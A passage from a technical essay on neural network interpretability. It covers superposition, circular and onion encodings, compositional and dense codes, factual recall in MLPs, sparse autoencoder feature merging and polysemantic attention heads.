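Adjacent days are much less useful for this test. The average of Monday and Tuesday lies 0.90 of the way from the center to the circle, so a straight path between them nearly follows the curve.

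The third edit changes Tuesday's coordinates from (0.62, 0.78) to (0, 0.78). The new point is 13 degrees from Wednesday and 39 degrees from Tuesday. Removing a supposed "Monday feature" would change the meaning of a text that never mentioned Monday.

The averaging and the removal must be done on the full activation vectors, because separate features might differ outside the plane. If all seven day directions lie in the plane, the average of Monday and Thursday is the same point as a weakly represented day between Tuesday and Wednesday. Later layers cannot treat the two differently, so the descriptions make the same predictions for this edit.

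Quantities with many possible values allow finer tests than days of the week do. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the current line's character count along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. Attention heads then twist this curve to help estimate how much room is left. The team used interventions to check that the model relies on these representations.

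A sparse autoencoder describes the same curve with a set of latents, each responding to a range of character counts. Someone who counted each latent as a separate feature could conclude that many features share a few dimensions, even though the model represents a single number. If the curve is the better description, small changes in the count near the edge of a latent's range should alter the model's behaviour smoothly. An abrupt change there would favour separate features.

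### Scaling the activations

A more general test is to multiply all of a layer's activations by the same number. If every feature has a fixed direction, this makes all of them stronger without changing their meaning. When Black and colleagues did this in the image classifier InceptionV1, the predicted class for a picture of a cougar changed to "cheetah". In a purely linear network without offsets, scaling would leave the most likely class unchanged.

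If scaling the activations changes which features appear to be present, that doesn't separate a nonlinear encoding from superposition, because superposition also relies on thresholds. Suppose interference gives an absent cheetah feature a reading of 0.4, and the next layer has a threshold of 0.5. Doubling the activations raises the reading to 0.8, so the cheetah feature now appears to be present even though its direction has not changed.

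Normalisation also affects the result. The version of InceptionV1 that Black and colleagues used includes batch normalisation, which after training subtracts a fixed average μ and divides by a fixed spread σ. Doubling an activation h therefore gives (2h − μ)/σ, which is generally not twice (h − μ)/σ. Chan objects that the finding may not apply to modern transformers, which normalise each activation vector by its own size before passing it to a layer. Doubling the vector then leaves the layer's input unchanged. The model's output can still change, because the doubled vector remains in the residual stream and whatever later layers add is only half as large relative to it.

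The change from cougar to cheetah is also small. Black and colleagues found that scaling often led to a related category, which suggests that directions keep much of their meaning over a range of scales.

### Othello and the choice of labels

Even a nonlinear probe that passes its controls may have been trained to predict the wrong feature. Li and colleagues' (2022) Othello model looked like a natural example of nonlinear encoding until Neel Nanda relabelled the pieces as the current player's or the opponent's. With those labels, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) could change the model's representation of the board by adding vectors to its activations.

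A linear probe can fail because it uses the wrong label, even when the encoding is linear. When a board-game model linearly encodes whether a piece belongs to the current player, a linear probe for black pieces works on black's turns. It works equally well on white's turns with the direction reversed, so the two directions cancel when all turns are pooled. Researchers should therefore train separate linear probes for different contexts before they conclude that an encoding is nonlinear. If a direction reliably reverses between contexts, another label, such as "current player's piece", may describe it better.

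Relabelling could make almost any encoding look linear, because we could call the coordinates of the activations its features. In Othello, the new label had a meaning independent of the activations, was directly useful for choosing legal moves, and led to edits that worked. A label that meets none of these conditions only restates the activations.

### How much of the information is linear?

The evidence for linear encoding is broad. Linear probes have found many properties in language models, including the language of a text and the latitude and longitude of places. Adding a feature's direction to the activations can steer a model's behaviour in the expected way. Chan thinks networks represent a lot of information linearly, mainly because probing and steering have worked, but he would be surprised if they never used nonlinear encodings.

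Some of this evidence comes from methods that can find only linear encodings, and Csordás and colleagues complain that the field is settling on such methods. A linear probe can't discover an onion code, and a researcher who sees the probe fail may drop the feature. We therefore can't infer what fraction of a network's information is linearly encoded from the number of successful linear probes.

The circles that Engels and colleagues describe are also only a limited exception to linear encoding. They call each circle linear in the sense that it lies within a linear subspace, though one with more than one dimension. They still treat a model's activations as a sum of many features, some of them multidimensional. This is compatible with superposition, because the subspaces for different features can overlap just as single directions can.

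Their search found few circles. They grouped GPT-2's autoencoder latents into 1,000 clusters and scored each cluster on whether it might be a feature with several dimensions. A cluster scored high if it could not be split either into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. The circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, but few of the other high-scoring clusters were easy to interpret. Such features may be rare, or they may have too many dimensions for people to recognise them in a plot.

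The onion code departs more sharply from linear encoding. However, only the smallest networks that Csordás and colleagues trained relied on it alone, and none of the networks was a language model.

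## What is a compositional code, and could one be recognised in a trained network?

The weekday circle and the onion code store properties that a researcher can name, even though no fixed direction gives their values. In Chan's most radical alternative to superposition, there may be no such properties. The network identifies each input by a combination of units, and no unit means anything on its own.

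Calling this a compositional code can confuse readers, because Olah uses "composition" for almost the opposite. In his 2023 note, composition means that independent features combine to describe an object, as when a "green" neuron and a "square" neuron together represent a green square. Each neuron has a clear meaning, though the "green" neuron might look polysemantic to someone who saw it respond to a frog, a lime and a traffic light and didn't notice that all three were green.

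Chan means a dense code, which gives each object an arbitrary pattern of neuron activity, like a serial number. With four on/off neurons, 16 objects can each get a different pattern. Each neuron is then on for eight objects, which need not have anything in common. Olah also discusses this code but calls it maximal superposition.

They disagree about what to count as a feature. If each whole object is a feature, then 16 features share four neurons, and the code meets the geometric definition of superposition. To see this, write "on" as +1 and "off" as −1, and let w be the pattern for one object. The product ⟨w, h⟩ is 4 when that object is present and at most 2 when any other object is, so

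ReLU((⟨w, h⟩ − 2)/2)

is 1 for that object and 0 for the other fifteen. The patterns overlap and a decoder recovers all of them, which gives a packing degree of 16/4 = 4. Chan would reply that a "feature" of this kind is only a name for one combination of bits.

The choice of words doesn't change the activations, but it affects how a researcher would explain them. A sparse autoencoder with 16 latents could reconstruct the activations perfectly by giving each object its own latent, but the explanation would be a lookup table as long as the list of objects. With a compositional code in Olah's sense, a researcher could describe the same objects using a few colours and shapes, and predict how the network represents unseen combinations.

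### Sixteen coloured shapes

Olah takes his examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on how neurons might represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, there are 16 objects and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible sets of objects. The last column counts how many of these sets a single neuron in the next layer could select, if it adds up weighted activations and fires when the sum exceeds a threshold:

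| Code | Neurons | What one neuron stands for | Sets that one threshold can select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | One coloured shape | 65,536 |
| Compositional | 8 | One colour or one shape | 6,902 |
| Dense | 4 | Nothing on its own | 1,882 |

With the local code, the next neuron can give every object its own weight, so it can select any set.

With the compositional code, an object's total is a weight for its colour plus a weight for its shape. Some weights select everything green, or everything that is green or square. But no weights select green squares and red circles without also selecting green circles or red squares. The totals for green squares and red circles would both have to exceed the threshold while the other two did not, which is impossible because the two pairs of totals have the same sum. The 6,902 sets are the ones without this conflict.

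With the dense code, which objects the next neuron can select depends on which pattern each object has. Four of the 16 objects are green. There are 1,820 possible sets of four objects, and a single threshold can select only 88 of these sets. If the patterns are assigned at random, there is therefore about a 5 per cent chance that a single threshold can pick out the green objects.

Suppose instead that two of the four neurons encode the colour and the other two encode the shape. The layer uses the same 16 patterns as before, and one threshold still selects 1,882 sets, but these now include the set of objects of each colour and of each shape. Whether a code is arbitrary therefore depends on how the patterns relate to the objects, and we cannot determine it by counting the neurons or how many of them are active.

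Thorpe's fourth code also mixes the two ideas. Neurons A and B together mean "green", for example, and D and E together mean "square". Each neuron responds to a few colours or a few shapes, so it is polysemantic. Olah describes the colours as in superposition with one another, and the shapes as in superposition with one another, while colour and shape still combine freely.

### Composition and superposition compete for space

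Mixing them has a limit. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ states. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2ⁿ states to tell the combinations apart, so n cannot exceed m. If only one item is ever present, the layer can store about 2ᵐ items. Between these extremes, the limit depends on how many features can be active together. For 20 neurons, which have 1,048,576 states, counting the combinations gives:

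| Features active at once | Most features the layer can store |
|---|---|
| Any number | 20 |
| At most three | 184 |
| At most two | 1,447 |
| At most one | 1,048,575 |

These are upper limits, because a decoder that must read each feature separately may need more neurons. They show why sparsity matters so much for superposition. When features rarely occur together, most combinations never arise, so the network can store more features in the states those combinations would have taken up.

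People often credit distributed representations with both generalising to new combinations and storing far more items than there are neurons. Olah argues that a network has to give up some of one to get more of the other. In a fully dense code, every state already represents an item, so no states are left for composition.

### Reading answers from binary digits

A dense code is only useful if later layers can decode it. Chan mentions constructions from learning theory that do this by bit extraction. A network that has to memorise an arbitrary yes or no for each of many inputs can store several answers as the binary digits of one number, then calculate whichever digit it needs. Mathematicians use this to prove lower bounds on a network's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs the network can label in every possible way by changing its weights.

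The answers yes, no, yes, yes can be written as the binary number 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes a method that extracts one digit at a time. For binary digits, each step starts with a number t, initially 0.6875, and extracts a 1 if t is at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise. The next t is 2t minus that digit.

| Step | t | Digit | Next t |
|---|---|---|---|
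| 1 | 0.6875 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The network returns the third answer by summing ReLU(digit + selector − 1) over all the digits, where the selector is 1 for the third digit and 0 for the others.

The comparison with 0.5 is harder. A ReLU network's output is continuous, while a digit jumps from 0 to 1. *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) notes that no such network can therefore extract the digits of every number between 0 and 1. It can only replace the jump with a steep ramp:

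digit = ReLU(1 + (t − 0.5)/δ) − ReLU((t − 0.5)/δ).

This function is 0 up to t = 0.5 − δ and 1 from t = 0.5 upwards. The largest four-digit binary number below 0.5 is 0.4375, so δ can be at most 0.0625 and the slope between the two points must be at least 16. Each extra digit doubles the minimum slope, so 20 digits require a slope of more than a million.

A network can use fewer layers by extracting several digits at once. In the construction from *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett et al., 2017), a block that extracts r digits has five layers and 5 × 2ʳ + r + 1 units. Extracting 16 digits therefore takes either 16 one-digit blocks of 12 units each or four four-digit blocks of 85 units each.

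Training is unlikely to find anything like this. In *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks* (2022), the bound on the size of the weights doubles with each extra bit. Chan points out that practical number formats cannot represent such weights accurately. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, and bfloat16, a common format for training, has eight. Gradient descent would also get little guidance, because the ramp is flat almost everywhere, so a small change in t usually leaves the digit unchanged.

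These objections apply to packing many answers into one number, but not to a dense code spread over many neurons. In the example with 16 objects, one ReLU with ordinary weights was enough to recognise each object. So even if no trained network extracts bits, networks could still use dense codes.

### How a language model looks up an athlete's sport

Chan thinks a dense code is most plausible where a network memorises a lot of data that has little structure. Facts about people come close to this, because knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help anyone guess that George Brett played baseball.

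In *Fact Finding*, a 2023 series of posts, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain how a language model stores such facts. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. They isolated five MLP layers, with about 10,000 neurons each, that did most of the recall. These layers receive the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and produce a linear representation of the sport. On a filtered set of athletes, this reduced model was right 86 per cent of the time.

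The team first considered whether individual neurons detect full names. A neuron that responded to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan, but these errors would average out if several neurons detected each athlete. Researchers could analyse this form of superposition one neuron at a time.

Three results contradicted it:

- The layers should have worked independently, but cutting the connections between them lowered performance.
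- The same neurons should have mattered for everything the model knew about Michael Jordan. Across nine facts about him, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another.
- The neurons that pass on the answer should have combined the two names themselves. The team measured this as the response to the full name, minus the response to each name without the other, plus the response to neither. The result is 0 if a neuron simply adds the names and positive if it detects their combination. Typically, only about 23 per cent of the effect came from neurons that both detected the combination and directly passed on the answer.

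The alternative was that early layers "hash" the name by giving each full name a pattern almost perpendicular to all the others, and later layers use that pattern to look up the sport. The hashed patterns would be close to a dense code, since Michael Jordan's pattern would be no more similar to Michael Smith's than to anyone else's.

To test this, the team swapped surnames. If a layer represents a name as one vector for the first name plus another for the surname, the average of its vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan equals the average for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. They measured the distance between these two averages and divided it by the distance for unrelated names. A result of 0 means the layer adds the two parts, and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than unrelated ones. The outputs of most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. With shuffled weights, they scored 0.2 to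 0.4, so training had made the layers break up this additive structure more than random layers do.

But the early layers weren't purely hashing. A linear probe for the sport started at about 50 per cent accuracy, where chance is 33, and improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. If the layers had only been hashing, the probe could not have found the sport until the lookup began. The early layers also produced larger outputs for the names of known athletes than for made-up combinations.

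Some of the neurons were meaningful. One responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. In other texts, it responded to the word "External" in "External Links" and to part of "goalkeeping".

Nanda and colleagues thought they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer the layers, and recommended treating them as a lookup table. Their failure is weak evidence for a dense code. They studied 1,500 facts in about 50,000 neurons, which left room for many explanations they didn't test. The network also ended up representing the sport itself linearly, so at most the intermediate steps were dense.

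### Storing many facts without bit extraction

Later work suggests how a network could store facts without making them readable from single neurons. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to favour the correct answer, so no single component holds the fact.

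Nichani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, prove that simple associative memories can store a number of facts proportional to their number of parameters. In a linear memory, each fact links a key vector kᵢ, such as the one for an athlete, to a value vector vᵢ, such as the one for a sport. The memory is the sum of the matrices vᵢkᵢᵀ. Multiplying it by the key for fact j gives

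‖kⱼ‖² vⱼ + the sum over all other facts i of ⟨kᵢ, kⱼ⟩ vᵢ.

The second part is interference, as in superposition, except that here the weights hold the overlapping items. This interference stays small if the keys are almost perpendicular, so it helps if early layers make similar names more distinct.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula for the weights of an MLP layer that stores facts in a related way. With a limited number of neurons, the layer approximates a memory that weights each value by the squared similarity between keys. Squaring reduces interference, since an overlap of 0.1 counts as 0.01. A layer with W parameters can store a number of facts proportional to W/log W. Each neuron in a large model has thousands of weights, so the layer can store many more facts than it has neurons, and storing one fact per neuron would waste most of its capacity. The capacity falls when the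 keys or values form clusters. The paper also shows that a transformer can use such a layer to recall facts.

These results concern arbitrary facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) measures storage by the number of parameters needed to store every possible assignment of values to keys. For countries and capitals, that includes the assignments in which Paris is the capital of the United States. A network that could store all of them could not rely on any pattern in the facts, so its neurons would respond to unrelated ones. The constructions show that efficient storage doesn't depend on packing answers into binary digits. They don't show how language models store facts, because real facts have patterns that a trained model may use.

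### Which colour belongs to which shape?

A compositional code can be ambiguous when it represents two objects at once. A red circle and a blue square activate the same neurons (red, blue, circle and square) as a red square and a blue circle. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) surveys ways a network could track which features belong together. Several of these could make neurons look polysemantic or make features hard to find.

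One solution is to give each object its own slot. If x and y are the vectors for the two objects, the network stores

r = Ax + By,

where A and B are different matrices. "Red" now has one direction when it describes the first object and another when it describes the second. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. With 100 attributes and two slots, a sparse autoencoder would find 200 directions. A researcher who counted them as 200 unrelated features would overestimate the number of concepts in the layer, and a neuron that responded to "red first object" and "square second object" would seem to mix unrelated things.

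Echo features could also explain why the direction that best predicts a behaviour is sometimes not the best one for changing it. A probe might detect toxic content through the copy that describes the previous word, while the model's next word depends more on the copy that describes the current word.

A network could instead multiply the two vectors, which gives every pair of attributes its own direction. A hundred attributes then produce 10,000 possible pairs. Many pairs would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn, even if it learned each attribute easily. Wattenberg and Viégas call these missing features dark matter. They found mixed evidence that real networks bind features by multiplication, with a largely negative result for the image-and-text model CLIP.

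Another method comes closer to a dense code. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found evidence that language models attach similar identifier vectors to tokens that belong together, much as a database links records through a shared number. The identifiers could be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as different objects get different ones. A coordinate in that part of activation space would then respond to unrelated things across texts, and collecting more examples would not reveal what they had in common. The information is in the match between two tokens, so a researcher has to compare them. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that linear probes and autoencoders may both fail to find a useful signal there.

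### Autoencoders that merge colour and shape

A sparse autoencoder may combine colour and shape in one latent even when the network keeps them separate. The sparsity penalty can favour one latent for a pair of features over a separate latent for each, as in the earlier example with a third latent along the diagonal.

Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this with inputs that each had one of two colours and one of two shapes. A small network stored the four features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. When the two features in each input had the same value, the autoencoders mostly learned pairs, such as "green square". Only one of five training runs with the same settings recovered any of the original features. When the values varied independently between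 0 and 1, the autoencoders learned the pairs even more cleanly.

In a comment, Chan objected that the pairs were the natural description of the first dataset, since all its points lie on the two diagonals. Anders agreed that those autoencoders had not really failed. The second dataset is less clear-cut because its points fill a square, so the features vary independently, but the penalty is still slightly lower for latents along the diagonals. If the colour and shape have values a and b, separate latents have a total activation of a + b, which averages 1. Latents along the diagonals have a total of √2 times the larger value, which averages about 0.94.

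Anders and colleagues then let 75 per cent of the inputs contain only a colour or only a shape. For those inputs, separate latents have the lower total, a instead of √2 a. Averaged over all inputs, separate latents have the lower total once about 22 per cent of inputs contain a single feature. At 75 per cent, the autoencoders found the original features more often, but not reliably. The penalty alone can't explain the remaining failures, so some of the autoencoders had probably got stuck during training. One commenter wondered whether this was largely or even entirely due to the very small number of dimensions.

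Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out when merging is the best choice for an autoencoder that has too few latents. They assume perpendicular features that are either present or absent. Suppose there are three features, i, j and k, but only two latents, both of which may be active at once. The autoencoder can represent j and k and ignore i, or it can use one latent for i and j together and the other for k. Merging gives the lower error if

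P(i and j) > P(j without i).

In other words, merging i and j in this way beats using separate latents only if i is present in more than half of the cases in which j is. Their correlation doesn't determine whether merging helps. If i and j are independent and each is present 60 per cent of the time, merging is better even though the correlation is zero. If j is present 10 per cent of the time and i occurs in 40 per cent of those cases and never otherwise, merging increases the error even though the correlation is about 0.6.

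By this rule, an autoencoder should not merge "green" and "square" if squares come equally often in four colours, but it might merge "green" and "frog". The rule covers only merging caused by a shortage of latents, and Anders and colleagues' autoencoders merged features even when they had enough latents. A latent for green squares is therefore poor evidence that the network itself stores green squares as a unit.

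Good explanations of the latents may not help either. Mencattini and colleagues tested nine common measures of autoencoder quality against their theory, which predicts that autoencoders with fewer active latents and smaller errors must be more polysemantic. No measure clearly followed the prediction, and the one based on explanations by a language model ranked 89 per cent of the relevant pairs of autoencoders in one set the wrong way round. This doesn't prove that the measure is wrong, because the theory describes the best possible autoencoders and those tested may fall short.

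### Testing for each kind of code

To recognise a compositional code, a researcher should check whether what holds for some combinations carries over to others. For the 16 coloured shapes, three tests have these expected results:

| Test | Local code | Compositional code | Arbitrary dense code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a linear probe for "green" without green squares, then test it on them | Fails | Succeeds | No better than chance |
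| Turn a green circle into a green square by adding the difference between a blue square and a blue circle | Fails | Succeeds | Usually fails |
| Flip one neuron | Adds or removes a whole object | Adds or removes one attribute | Produces an unrelated object |

The held-out combination is essential to the first test. Olah points out that a linear probe can detect "red" in a local code by adding up the neurons for all the red objects, even though the code has no feature for red. This probe fails on a red object missing from its training data, because it has learned no weight for that object's neuron. To test whether the network itself generalises, the researcher would also have to leave the combination out of the network's training data.

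The second test is another form of the surname swap. To be convincing, it should include putting the edited activations back into the network and checking that the network behaves as if its input were a green square. It also needs a comparison with random weights, because the shuffled layers in *Fact Finding* kept much of the additive structure without having learned anything. Passing the test doesn't rule out superposition, because the edit also works in Thorpe's mixed code, where colours and shapes combine freely even though their neurons are polysemantic.

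Flipping one neuron gives a clear result only because every pattern in the dense code represents an object. If 16 objects had random patterns over 100 neurons, two patterns would typically differ at about 50 of them, so a researcher would have to change many neurons at once to turn one object into another. Moving gradually from one object's pattern to another's may be more informative. The midpoint between a red square and a blue square might represent purple in a compositional code, but there is no reason to expect it to represent anything in an arbitrary code.

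In all three tests, the main evidence for a dense code is that the test fails, but a test can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong attributes. For example, the probes for black and white pieces in Othello failed even though the network had a simple linear code for the current player's pieces. Shuffling the labels can show whether the proposed attributes predict anything, but it can't rule out better ones.

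Jake Mendel similarly remarked on a draft of Chan's post that, even if networks learned dense codes, none of the available techniques could cleanly distinguish them from other causes of polysemanticity. The tests above are a reasonable answer for compositional codes in Olah's sense, but the remark still appears to hold for dense codes in language models. The newer work on fact storage explains how to build efficient memories but not how to detect them, and the theory of merged latents starts from features already known.

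A network can be hard to interpret even when researchers know every item. Nanda and colleagues also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, and found them no easier to interpret than the language model's handling of athletes' names. Because the labels are random by design, a researcher can at least check that these small networks have no attributes to discover. With a language model, they would have to rule out every attribute the model might have learned.

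## How do the three explanations apply to attention heads?

Attention heads can also respond to several unrelated things, but this is weaker evidence of superposition in heads than in neurons. A neuron outputs one number, while a head outputs a vector, so a single head can perform several unrelated tasks and keep their results separate without relying on other heads.

### How a head works

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector in the residual stream. From this vector, an attention head calculates three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits what happens next into two parts.

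The queries and keys determine where the head looks. The score sⱼ of token j is the inner product of its key with the current token's query. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

Aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (the sum of exp(sₖ) over all tokens k up to the current one).

The value and output matrices determine what the head copies. Their product, M, transforms each token's vector xⱼ, and the head adds the weighted total to the residual stream at the current token:

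output = A₁Mx₁ + A₂Mx₂ + …

A head's value vectors often have only 64 or 128 dimensions, even in models whose residual stream has thousands. The rank of M can't exceed that number, so the head's output stays within a subspace of at most that many dimensions.

### Several jobs in one head

Suppose M is the sum of two rank-one maps, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another:

M = o₁r₁ᵀ + o₂r₂ᵀ.

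Let r₁ and r₂ be perpendicular and have length 1, and likewise o₁ and o₂. For a token with x = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂, the result is

Mx = f₁o₁ + f₂o₂.

Later layers can recover f₁ and f₂ exactly by projecting onto o₁ and o₂. The head does two possibly unrelated jobs without superposition. This resembles the rotated orthogonal features described earlier, except that the orthogonal directions all lie within one head's output.

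A head with 64 dimensions can do up to 64 such jobs without overlap. A 65th would have to overlap with the others in what it reads or writes, because 65 perpendicular rank-one maps would add up to a matrix of rank 65, and the head's matrix has rank at most 64. Some jobs use more than one dimension. Copying any word in the vocabulary, for example, could use most of a head's dimensions.

The attention weights can become the limit much sooner, because a head has only one set of them for each current token. If one job needs content from token p and another needs content from token q, the head might give each token a weight of 0.5, and both results come out at half strength. If token p also contains content of the second kind, the head copies that too. Perpendicular directions don't prevent either problem, but both disappear if the two jobs are never needed at the same current token.

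*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that seems to work this way. Researchers already knew that the head helped measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, which the model splits into two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three jobs. But its behaviour still isn't fully understood. For example, it attends strongly between the two tokens of a year only when the year is between 1000 and 1986.

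Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head uses superposition. They argue that a polysemantic neuron always involves superposition, because it writes in only one direction and later layers need other neurons to separate its meanings. This doesn't follow under the definitions given earlier, because in the 45-degree rotation later layers also need both neurons to separate the features, even though the feature directions are perpendicular.

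### How common are polysemantic heads?

In a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLP layers, one head does at least three things that affect the model's predictions. This table shows what happened on prompts made to resemble computer code when the head could attend only to the marker at the start of the text:

| What the head normally attends to | Prompts | Correct top prediction, normal | Correct top prediction, head disabled |
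|---|---|---|---|
| The token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (induction) | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| An earlier line break with a bigger indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| The token just before the current one | 50 | 100% | 80% |

Disabling the head at other positions in the prompts had little effect. On ordinary training data, it mostly attended to the previous few tokens, but many of its roughly five million attention patterns fitted none of the categories the researchers had defined. They did not work out how the head combines its jobs.

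In GPT-2 Small, at least 90 per cent of the 144 heads appear to have several unrelated roles. About 9 per cent looked plausibly monosemantic and another 5 per cent mostly monosemantic, though the 90 per cent estimate evidently counts this second group as polysemantic. The estimate is based on the ten sparse autoencoder latents most closely associated with each head. Some heads may have further roles outside the top ten, but ten latents with different contents could also all reflect one general operation.

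*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) analyzed one GPT-2 Small head that helps complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to". It used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one maps with perpendicular directions. One direction separated names from actions, with an average value of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for actions. Another responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention, and a third picked out the first token of the text.

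The decomposition makes the directions perpendicular whatever the head is doing. If a head did two equally strong jobs that read from perpendicular directions but write to directions 60 degrees apart, the decomposition would return two perpendicular directions, each an equal mixture of the two jobs. The roles that Ahmad and colleagues found may also be related, since separating names from actions and detecting names could both help the head find the right name.

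### Competition for attention

The softmax makes a head's behaviour nonlinear, because attention to one token takes weight away from the others. Suppose a head gives a score of 6 to tokens of type A, 3 to type B and 0 to anything else:

| Tokens in the text | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on the other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and one other | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| B and one other | – | 0.95 | 0.05 |

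The head follows a single rule, attending to A if there is one and otherwise to B. A researcher who found it attending to A in some texts and B in others might conclude that it had two unrelated functions. Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads use rules like this. They have so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, which cannot reveal competition between several.

Elhage and colleagues describe one-layer transformers without MLPs partly as collections of skip-trigrams, rules that make token C more likely when the current token is B and A occurred earlier. Competition also limits this common description, because the rules' effects don't simply add up. In the table, A reduces the effect of B from 0.95 to 0.05 even though nothing about B has changed.

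The head still writes B's content in the same direction, MxB, and only the amount changes, so this is not a nonlinear encoding in the sense used earlier. A clearer example involves MLP neurons rather than attention heads. It comes from another softmax, the one that turns a model's final scores into probabilities for the next token.

Anthropic's January 2024 update describes one-layer transformers that Chen and Olah trained with a penalty to make their MLP activations sparse. One neuron responded to three kinds of input, including "it" and "and", and no other neuron was active to tell them apart. The model still made sensible predictions for each because it could also use information in the residual stream.

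They then trained a model in which the MLP's output replaced the residual stream, so this information was no longer available. One neuron in this model fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy", and again no other active neuron distinguished the two cases. The model predicted words such as "was" and "said" when the neuron fired weakly, and "acy" when it fired strongly.

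An example from the same update shows how the output layer can read such a code. As in the earlier example of poetry, dice and boats, a neuron's activation x is 1, 2 or 3 for three features, here A, B and C. The output scores are x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8:

| x | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | A (72%) |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | B (58%) |
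| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | C (72%) |

Multiplying all the scores by 100 makes each choice almost certain. The diplomacy neuron shows that training can produce this kind of code, but its model had an unusual penalty and no direct path around the MLP, and performed much worse as a result. A head could in principle use its attention weight in the same way, but the update doesn't report one that does.

### One operation on many contents

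A head can also look polysemantic because it applies one operation to many kinds of content. Gould and colleagues found successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". A researcher who listed the inputs would find days and numbers, but the head returns the next item in both cases.

The distinction affects how many dimensions the head needs for the task. Suppose a head maps each item in three seven-item lists to its successor. If all 21 items have independent directions and the head stores each successor separately, it needs up to 21 dimensions. But if the model uses a compositional code in Olah's sense, representing each item as the sum of a vector for its list and a vector for its place, all the items lie in at most ten dimensions. The head can then keep the list vector and change the place vector to the next one.

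Some attention heads contribute to several sequence tasks, which is consistent with such sharing. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) tested three tasks, including sequences of numerals and of number words. Removing any one of four heads reduced performance by more than 20 per cent on all three. However, a head could matter to every task without computing successors, for instance by detecting that the text contains a sequence. A stronger test would be to estimate the successor operation from two of the tasks and check whether it predicts the head's output on the third.

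Even a successor head may do more than one thing. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that successor heads also copy tokens, complete acronyms and favour numbers greater than an earlier one. Favouring greater numbers might be related to succession, but completing acronyms seems harder to connect to it.

Luger and colleagues discuss a less clear case, a head that helps answer multiple-choice questions but also takes part in classifying sentiment and following dialogues, using different features for each task. They suspect it has one general function, which is to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. The features for a correct answer and for other relevant content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. For the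 line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

The researchers are not fully convinced, because they examined only a few examples and can't state the head's proposed role precisely enough to test it. "Relevant content" could cover almost anything, much as "poetry or dice" could count as one concept.

Their third example is a more precise rule, although it covers only part of what the head does. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed all were in one country, when one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The head therefore seems to apply the same comparison to many countries, rather than having a separate job for each.

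### Jobs that need several heads

Several heads can also share jobs, which is called attention superposition when there are more jobs than heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports an experiment in which Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers to learn skip-trigrams. They chose rules in which several current tokens attend to the same earlier token but require different outputs. A single head can't implement these rules together without errors, because what it copies depends only on the token it attends to. When there were more rules than heads, each rule used at least two heads.

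A constructed example shows how two heads can handle three rules. The earlier token is always A, and the current token is B₁, B₂ or B₃. When head 1 attends to A, it adds 4, −4 and 1 to the scores of C₁, C₂ and C₃. Head 2 adds −4, 4 and 1. Each head gives A either its full attention or none:

| Current token | Head 1's weight on A | Head 2's weight on A | C₁ | C₂ | C₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 1 |
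| B₂ | 0 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| B₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

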